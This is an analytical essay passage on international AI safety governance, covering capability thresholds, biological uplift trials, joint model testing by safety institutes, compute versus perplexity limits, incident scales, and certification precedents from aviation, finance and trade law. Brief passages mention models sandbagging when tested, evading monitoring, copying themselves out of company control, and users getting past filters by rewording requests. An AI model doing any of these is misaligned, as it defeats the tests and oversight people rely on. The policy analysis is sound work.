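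IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) followed six months later with proposals for enforcement. Each state would have a domestic authority, and developers would have to show it that their systems will not cross the red lines. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance).

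The scientists also proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model is close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. The statement does not give figures for the thresholds, and it is not binding on states.

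The Singapore Consensus has a wider membership. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in a personal capacity. Its purpose is narrower, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes itself as a consensus on research, "not a policy document". For biological risk, its priorities include studies of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, paired with "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". So experts from rival countries and companies agree that thresholds should be worked out, but they have not agreed on any.

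### From one sentence to a rule

Suppose countries A and B both adopt the norm on biological weapons word for word, but define "serious help" differently. A defines it as letting a novice do what previously took a trained biologist, and B as letting a trained biologist do something new. A model that guides users through basic laboratory technique could count as serious help under A's definition but not B's. The reverse might be true of a model that proposes a genetic change no beginner could make.

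The two countries also need the same baseline. If A compares the model with a textbook and B compares it with the best open-weight model, B will find that the model adds less help. B's rule will also loosen every time somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model.

Next they choose a test. A bank of written questions is quicker than an uplift study, in which one group of volunteers gets the model and the internet, another gets only the internet, and researchers compare how many in each group complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Casper and Mindermann report that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse. Such a model would fail a question bank in A, but it could pass a laboratory trial in B, because a volunteer who has the right answer may still be unable to keep a cell culture alive. Either test can miss an ability if the model recognises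 that it is being tested and underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose countries A and B both choose the trial and set the limit at an uplift of 10 percentage points. Each group has 100 people, and 16 succeed with the model while 10 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 6 points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 15. A blocks a model only if the measured uplift exceeds 10 points, so the developer can release it there. B allows a release only if the trial rules out an uplift above 10 points, so the developer has to wait there. At the same success rates, the trial would need about 540 people in each group to meet B's rule. A third country might set the limit in relative terms, and the model would look worse there because it raised the number of successes by 60%.

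Countries can also disagree about the safeguards they require once a model crosses the limit. Country A might accept a filter that blocks 99% of a list of dangerous requests, while Country B wants one that withstands 200 hours of attack by specialists. Even with the first filter, a user who tried 100 wordings of a request would succeed 63% of the time if each wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through. Neither rule offers much protection for an open-weight model, because users can remove the filter.

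Exceptions can also make a shared standard apply unequally. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic has allowed for weakening its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without similar ones. If country A wrote that exception into law and country B did not, one careless company anywhere in the world could release A's developers from the duty.

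Finally, somebody has to report the result. If A's developer sends its ministry only a verdict while B's developer sends a state laboratory the full test record, B's officials cannot check A's claim. But a detailed record of a biology test could help an attacker, so the rule has to state who may see which parts.

With invented numbers, a tighter version of the norm could read as follows:

- Before release, an accredited laboratory runs a trial of the model with its safeguards off. Each group has at least 540 adults with no laboratory training, who attempt a specified stand-in task.
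- The developer may release the model if the trial rules out an uplift of more than 10 points over internet access alone.
- Otherwise, the developer must add safeguards that a second laboratory cannot defeat in 200 hours.
- Within ten days, the laboratories send their full records to the home authority and a summary to every other party.

People could dispute every number in it, but assessors in A and B would now be asking the same questions.

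### When institutes test the same model

Two laboratories can apply the same rule and still get different results. Three joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes show how. The network is a group of government-backed testing bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, and none tested whether AI models would help with biological weapons.

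In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores they recorded on two public benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer.

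| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The first maths scores differed by up to 6.5 points. The teams compared code and logs and found that the scores differed because their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and because they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

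The gap in reading scores reflected deliberate choices. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four worked examples.

If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with the limit at 80, the American institute would have blocked the model and the other two would have cleared it. Putting less effort into the instructions tends to make a model look weaker, and therefore safer on such a test. A government that wanted to clear its own national champion could therefore put less work into the test instead of falsifying the results. A common standard has to set a minimum level of effort or count the highest score that any accredited laboratory obtains. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance and reporting a range of scores across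 different instructions, both of which would make a low-effort test easier to spot.

The second exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists the nine as Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on its own platform. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked them. Kenyan staff annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Kenya therefore took part without being able to check the result independently.

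In the third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, the institutes tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants translated the tasks from English into eight languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task or completed a harmless one safely. Depending on the language, the larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of tasks, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 14% to 35%. The highest pass rates in the earlier, conversational exercise were about 99%, but the tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models.

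Scoring was another source of disagreement. Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators judged it separately. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin. So a country that relies on AI judges will probably pass more systems than one that uses human assessors, by a margin that varies with the language. Humans also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent leaks a patient's data by sending it to a doctor without anonymising it.

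The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran a separate set of cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. They gave two other models ten attempts at each task. Changing the agent's instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, while the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A rule must therefore state whether one success in ten counts as having the ability. For cyberattacks and pathogens it should, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

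The network has shown that willing governments can find out why their results differ, but it has not yet tried this with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a common standard. Neither is listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

### Training compute or perplexity

A trial with more than 1,000 volunteers is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so regulators need a cheaper way to decide which models require one. The EU and California use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the Californian one of 10^26.

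A developer can work this out before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. If a new method reached the same ability with a tenth of the calculations, the model above would need only 6 × 10^24 and would fall below both thresholds without being any safer.

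On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an alternative in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p over all tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

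Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay behind it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, when they would set the next limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive and president made a broader appeal eight days later for "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people.

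Unlike compute, perplexity reflects improvements in efficiency, and a commentator quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers it for this reason. But perplexity is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 105. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 210, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. A rule against scores below 0.68 would then restrict the second model but not the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference if both companies used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,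 think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but identified three drawbacks. The most serious is that the loss figure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code.

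Models with similar loss can differ considerably in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a broad capability measure as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

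Kaplan also argues that a developer could worsen its score on purpose with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens was meant to worsen the score.

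Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would also track a model's abilities once all its training is complete, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much models would continue to improve under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

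Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a first standard that others could build on. They want a third party to judge compliance, and would prefer to also restrict research on better training methods. Without that restriction, companies would accumulate unused improvements, and anyone who got past the limit, whether by violating it or through theft, could advance very quickly.

For a treaty, how easily a measure can be checked probably matters more than how good it is. A foreign inspector can estimate compute from a data centre's hardware, but measuring perplexity requires access to the raw model, whose developer has an interest in the result. Compute can also include the calculations used in reinforcement learning, which perplexity leaves out by definition.

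A model's compute and its perplexity on ordinary text are not enough to determine whether it breaches the norm on biological weapons. If a developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, the model would become safer, but neither number would change much. Both are better used to decide which models must take the full test.

### Grading incidents

Some failures will occur even if every developer passes its tests, so governments also need common terms for reporting them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) shows that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. A raw count gives an offensive chatbot reply the same weight as a leak of instructions for making a pathogen.

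The nuclear industry solved a similar problem with the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event by its effect on people and the environment, by the loss of barriers and control inside the plant, and by how many layers of defence failed. The highest of the three ratings counts, so an accident that hurts nobody can reach level 3 if almost nothing was left to prevent a disaster. Mengesha values such a scale for its speed, because everyone already knows what the terms mean when a crisis begins.

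An AI scale on the same model might look like this, with invented levels and deadlines:

| Level | What happened | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A minor fault, with several safeguards still working | Nobody outside the company |
| 2 | One important safeguard failed and others held | Home authority within 15 days |
| 3 | Dangerous help reached users, or one defence was left; no known injuries | Home authority within 24 hours, affected countries within 72 |
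| 4–5 | Deaths or the loss of an essential service, in one country or region | All parties within 24 hours |
| 6–7 | Mass casualties, or severe harm in many countries | All parties immediately |

Suppose a developer in country A updates its chatbot, accidentally switches off the filter for dangerous biology questions, and doesn't notice for nine days. In that time, 40 users in six countries receive answers the filter would have blocked. One of them, in country B, gets instructions for growing a dangerous virus and then orders DNA to make it. The supplier screens the order and refuses it, and nobody is hurt.

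Under the scale above, the event is level 3, because dangerous help reached users and the supplier's check was the last defence. A must therefore tell the other five countries within 72 hours, while B's police can still find the buyer. If A's ministry looked only at injuries, it would rate the event 0 and tell no one, and B would not learn about a possible attacker on its territory.

A month later, investigators discover that another user bought from a supplier that does no screening, and that two people have died. The rating rises to 4, and every party to the agreement must be told. Early ratings are often too low. Japanese regulators first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then at 5, and a month after it began at 7. An AI scale should therefore allow provisional ratings, with no penalty for a government that revises one. Otherwise, officials will wait until they are sure before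 rating an incident.

AI incidents are harder to grade than nuclear ones, which can be compared by radiation dose. Mengesha gives examples of hard cases, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. Published worked examples would help officials rate such cases consistently, and a warning sent over a US–China incident channel would then mean the same thing to both governments. Mengesha also proposes that companies and governments file advance plans for responding to specified scenarios.

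### Standards for an immature science

Critics of early standards can argue that any number written now will soon be outdated and that a treaty would make it hard to remove. The perplexity metric is a good example. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Its models still became much more capable over that period, mostly through later stages of training. If governments had agreed in 2023 to measure progress by perplexity alone, they would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

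Supporters of common rules concede much of this. The IDAIS signatories wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist and that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. The institutes knew in 2024 that two of their benchmarks were probably already so easy that good models and better ones would get similar scores.

The usual reply is to put the norm in the treaty and the numbers in an annex that the parties revise on a schedule. IDAIS proposed regular updates to its list of verified practices. States have already accepted such an arrangement for real obligations in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all parties without new ratification. An AI annex could require a review every six months and give each test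 an expiry date. Laboratories could run the old and new tests side by side for one round, so that a change of method is not mistaken for a change in the models.

A government whose companies are about to fail a test can use a scheduled review to weaken it, and if changes need unanimity, one country can keep an obsolete test in force. If the parties cannot agree, a sensible default would be to keep the old limit and let any accredited laboratory add a harder test, so that stalling would not exempt anyone from the rules.

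Waiting also has a downside. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger point lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it and understood the stakes. With an agreed limit on AI, each government would know when the others had promised to act, even though the limit would not reveal the true danger point.

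The objection is also stronger against some parts of a standard than others. Governments can require developers to register models, keep test records and report incidents by a deadline without settling any scientific dispute. A limit on biological uplift is harder to set but feasible, because researchers can count how many volunteers complete a task. The objection is strongest for loss of control, where a model that detects a test may hide the behaviour the test is meant to find. For that risk, a standard written now should require developers to disclose their methods and results to outside experts, and should not set a pass mark until there is a test reliable enough to justify one.

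## Applying one standard equally to every country

Once governments have a standard that assessors can test against, they need a way to hold every country to it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed proposal for states to create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries while national regulators continued to supervise companies. A country without a certificate would lose access to IAIO members' markets and possibly to advanced chips.

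### How certification would work

The IAIO would agree minimum standards with national regulators, and each member would write them into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that countries license models that take more than 10^24 calculations to train, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's current one, and they expect it to change as training methods improve.

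IAIO auditors would then check whether a country had adopted the standards and whether its regulator could enforce them, so a country with an excellent law but no inspectors would fail. Jurisdictional certification is their finding that the country's own oversight is good enough.

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, partly to protect secrets. An international inspector inside a leading laboratory could learn how it trains its models and take that knowledge to a rival. If only the home regulator enters the laboratory, it can pass on evidence of compliance without revealing the methods. A home regulator can also act quickly, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to refer nuclear violations to the UN Security Council. The drawback is that the IAIO would depend heavily on what each regulator chose to show it. Countries too small to run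 their own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies.

Members would impose the penalties through their trade laws. Each would adopt a market access condition, a rule that lets a product be sold only if it, or its country of origin, meets a standard. Under this condition, members would refuse goods and services whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

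Trager and colleagues add an option that makes the penalties harder to avoid. To be certified, a country must have the trade restrictions in its own law, so a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would put its own certificate at risk. In most agreements, by contrast, members decide each time whether to punish a violator, and each would prefer the others to bear the cost.

Suppose developers in country C earn $10 billion a year, $3 billion of it at home, $6 billion in member countries and $1 billion elsewhere. C's law repeats the international standard word for word. But the auditors find that its regulator has six technical staff and that 7 of the 12 large models it licensed never had an independent test. The IAIO gives C six months to fix this, but C does nothing and its certificate lapses.

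C's developers now lose up to $6 billion of their $10 billion, and chip exporters in member countries stop deliveries. A careful developer that paid for independent tests of all its models loses its foreign customers just as careless developers do, so it has a strong reason to press the government for a better regulator.

C then gives its new regulator the power to stop a release and asks the IAIO to test models while the regulator hires staff. Two of the seven untested models fail, and their developers withdraw them. When the auditors return, the regulator has already blocked one release. The IAIO restores the certificate fourteen months after it lapsed, and members' markets reopen under the same laws that closed them, though some customers will have found other suppliers by then.

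### What governments have done with the idea

No government appears to have adopted the proposal. The closest step is the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from about 20 countries signed it in September. The call asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It does not mention certifying countries or imposing trade penalties.

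*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the signatories on 22 September, and the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not among them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

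Companies have also asked for an international body. In a June post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI said it wanted one that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development. Such a body would do more than the IAIO, which would only certify minimum rules.

Komaitis supports mandatory testing but doubts that a new central institution is the right way to get it. He would build expertise from the bottom up, as with the internet, where separate organisations handle technical standards and address allocation. The IAIO is less centralised than the overseer he objects to, because national regulators would do the inspections. But his point about expertise still applies, because if governments depend on companies for their evidence about a model, auditors who review those governments will depend on the same evidence.

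### Aviation: everyone is audited, and large markets punish

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, is the closest working precedent. It sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic control. Auditors ask every country the same questions, and ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers, which averages only around 70% worldwide.

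Given that average, most countries would fail an aviation audit under the rule that Trager and colleagues propose for AI, which would certify countries that "achieve and maintain full compliance". ICAO reserves its most serious warning, a "significant safety concern", for failures that put flights at risk. An AI body would likewise need to distinguish a regulator that files its reports late from one that licenses untested models.

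ICAO can't ground an airline. Penalties come from countries with large aviation markets, above all the United States, whose Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards. If a government falls short, its airlines can't start or expand services to the United States. China's civil aviation law recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements match or exceed ICAO's minimum.

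The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, after which Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico during those 28 months, so they benefited from their own government's decision. A similar arrangement in AI would let the American or Chinese government exclude its own developers' competitors.

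Some powerful states have failed to meet international aviation safety standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded India's safety rating in January 2014 for more than a year. In 2022 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) issued a safety concern about Russia, which had put foreign-owned leased aircraft on its own register while they were still registered abroad.

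Other countries have treated the United States more leniently, even after a failure in its own oversight. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model within a day of the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. But countries acted only against that model, and no major aviation market treated the United States as an unsafe jurisdiction or barred its airlines in general. AI resembles this case more than Mexico's, because the oversight that matters most to other countries is in the country where companies build the product.

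Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. This improvement is weak evidence that auditing governments makes flying safer, because ICAO made those audits compulsory for all members only in 1999, when aircraft had already become far more reliable.

### Money laundering: a public list with a high price

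The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, has 40 recommendations on preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from other countries check each jurisdiction's laws against the recommendations and judge whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as prosecuting launderers and confiscating their money. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. The worst go on a "black list", and FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against some of them.

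FATF imposes no fines, but banks read its list and charge more, ask for more documents or stop dealing with the listed country. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows to emerging and developing economies by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For an economy of $100 billion, that is $7.6 billion less foreign money, although the loss of income would be smaller. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used data on payments between banks and found a milder effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer cross-border payments and no change in the number they sent. Both figures are uncertain because countries are often listed when investors already have other reasons to avoid them.

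The threat does change laws. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules under the 40 recommendations by 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But FATF found that many countries still had trouble using those laws effectively, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know how far the regime has reduced it. A government under pressure can pass a law in months but needs years to build a competent agency, so an AI certificate based mainly on statutes would reward the easier part of the work.

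Iran, North Korea and Myanmar have been on the black list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Its grey list has included Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and also Iceland and Malta, so rich and European countries can be listed too. No member of the G7 has been on the grey list. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, a basic weakness in a system meant to trace dirty money. The United States stayed off the list because it did well on many other outcomes, and FATF's published criteria count failures across the whole system. FATF did apply its rules in this case, but those rules can let a country pass despite one very serious weakness.

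FATF's treatment of Russia is harder to defend. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not list the country in the following years, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The EU's own list of high-risk countries adds another inequality because it covers only countries outside the Union. It could not include Malta, Croatia and Bulgaria when FATF grey-listed them.

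Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, draws on the same field in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) to argue that an AI pact can work without trust if cheating is "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". FATF's record shows that listing a country can make failure to meet a standard costly for a medium-sized economy, but there is much less evidence that it can do so for a superpower.

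### Banking: equal grades and no penalty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets minimum standards for the capital that banks hold against losses. The standards aren't legally binding. Since 2012 the committee has sent teams to compare members' rules with them and published the resulting grades, on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant.

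In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. The assessors examined 14 parts of the EU's rules and found eight compliant and four largely compliant. They gave a lower grade to the rules that let large banks estimate their own credit risk, and the lowest grade to the rules on losses from derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The EU had exempted banks from holding some of the required capital when they traded derivatives with certain customers, including many ordinary companies. The Committee graded the United States "largely compliant" at the same time and had graded China compliant the year before.

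The committee publicly gave the EU, one of the world's most powerful regulators, a worse mark than China, using the same method for both. This is the best evidence from any of the three regimes that assessors can judge large jurisdictions by the rules they apply to everyone. But the EU suffered no penalty, and it kept the disputed exemption when it revised its banking law almost ten years later, in 2024.

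The grades still had some effect. Several countries, including China and Brazil, corrected parts of their rules during the assessment because that improved the published result. Grading seems to fix mistakes and differences that nobody cares about much. It fails when a government has deliberately chosen a weaker rule to help its own companies, which is the main thing an AI agreement would have to prevent.

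Basel has a shared standard and a shared method of judging, which are two of the conditions for equal application defined in the first section. Aviation and anti-money-laundering rules add consequences, but these vary with the size of the country. Like Basel, an IAIO could grade large members and publish the detailed findings, even when it decides to certify them. Members would then at least know when they were trading with a powerful country that had failed to meet part of the standard.

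### What trade law requires

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not treat a product from one member worse than the same product from another, and with few exceptions they may not ban imports. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would break the second rule and probably the first, so its defenders would have to justify it under an exception.

Trager and colleagues think WTO rules could allow trade restrictions that enforce AI safety standards. The WTO agreements on goods and services both allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, and both have an exception for essential security interests. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues argue that AI's risks easily make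 the aim important enough, and that the other factors would depend on how the restrictions were designed.

The security exception has limits, even though it covers action that a country "considers necessary". In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that judges can check whether the conditions for using the exception exist, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A ban that continued for years in peacetime, against a friendly country with a weak regulator, would be hard to defend under the exception.

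#### The shrimp case

WTO judges have ruled on a scheme that closely resembled jurisdictional certification. Under a 1989 law, the United States banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that drown sea turtles. Exporting countries could avoid the ban if the US government certified that their rules protected turtles about as well as American ones. In practice, their boats had to use nets with an escape hatch. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

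In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may restrict shrimp imports to protect turtles, even when the fishing takes place abroad. It still ruled against the United States because officials had applied the import ban unequally. They had given some Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt, but gave the four Asian countries that brought the case about four months. They had also negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas without making a comparable effort with the four Asian countries. These differences amounted to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination", which no exception to WTO trade rules allows.

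The United States kept the law but changed its guidelines. Officials began to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to the American one, gave countries more opportunity to state their case, and tried to negotiate an agreement in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia challenged the ban again. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban and ruled that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement.

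An AI ban could easily repeat each of the original faults:

| Fault in the 1998 shrimp ban | The same fault in an AI ban | A safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Countries had to copy the American programme | Countries must set up an American-style licensing agency | Accept any system that produces equivalent test results |
| Some countries got three years' notice, others four months | Founders get two years to comply, later members get weeks | Give every country the same notice |
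| The United States negotiated seriously with only some exporters | Founders settle the standard among allies and present it to the rest | Offer all affected countries talks before the ban starts |
| Applicants got no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal | Auditors refuse a certificate and call the evidence secret | Give reasons, a right of reply and an appeal |
| The ban covered turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries | The ban covers a well-tested model from an uncertified country | Let a developer qualify through direct inspection |

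The last row is the hardest for the IAIO, because its central idea is to certify countries rather than companies. The careful developer in country C is in the same position as a fisherman who used the right nets in the waters of an uncertified country. The United States later let in shrimp caught with the right nets even from countries without a certificate. An AI scheme could similarly let the careful developer submit to direct IAIO monitoring, which Trager and colleagues already include as a service to governments. That would strengthen the legal case but reduce the pressure on C's government, since C's best companies would no longer need their government to improve.

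There is still a decent argument for a country-wide rule. A turtle-safe net works whatever the government does, but a model that was safe at launch may need a regulator to order a repair or investigate an incident months later. Members would have to show that direct inspection could not meet that need.

#### International standards and who may join

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade tells members to base their product rules on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A rule that follows one of these standards for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002 the EU lost a case to Peru because it had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier. Trager and colleagues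 suggest that IAIO standards could give an AI ban this protection.

Whether the rules of the International AI Organization (IAIO) would count as an international standard depends on who can join. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a regional agreement's rules as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. If a few allies founded the IAIO and then chose whom to admit, a ban based on its rules would face the same problem. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says that a few major players might start the scheme. Those founders could lower the legal risk by opening it to every country on published terms from the first day.

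Trade law leaves other questions open. Most AI reaches foreign customers over the internet and probably counts as a service, and a country's duty to open its services market depends partly on which sectors it has promised to open. Enforcement is also weak. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses before a panel can stall the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Careful design would therefore matter less for winning a trade dispute than for persuading countries outside the scheme that it isn't protectionist.

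### Military systems

Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, excluding systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Governments usually make similar exclusions in their own laws. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that comparable exclusions recur across the countries it covers. States often publish no rules for these systems, so outsiders can't tell whether they have any.

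The exemption for military projects could defeat the purpose of the standard. A government could hide a dangerous training run from the auditors by giving the developer a defence contract and classifying the project. In the two-country game, this would give a country the advantage of lax rules without the penalty. An AI system that escaped from a military laboratory would do as much damage as one that escaped from a company.

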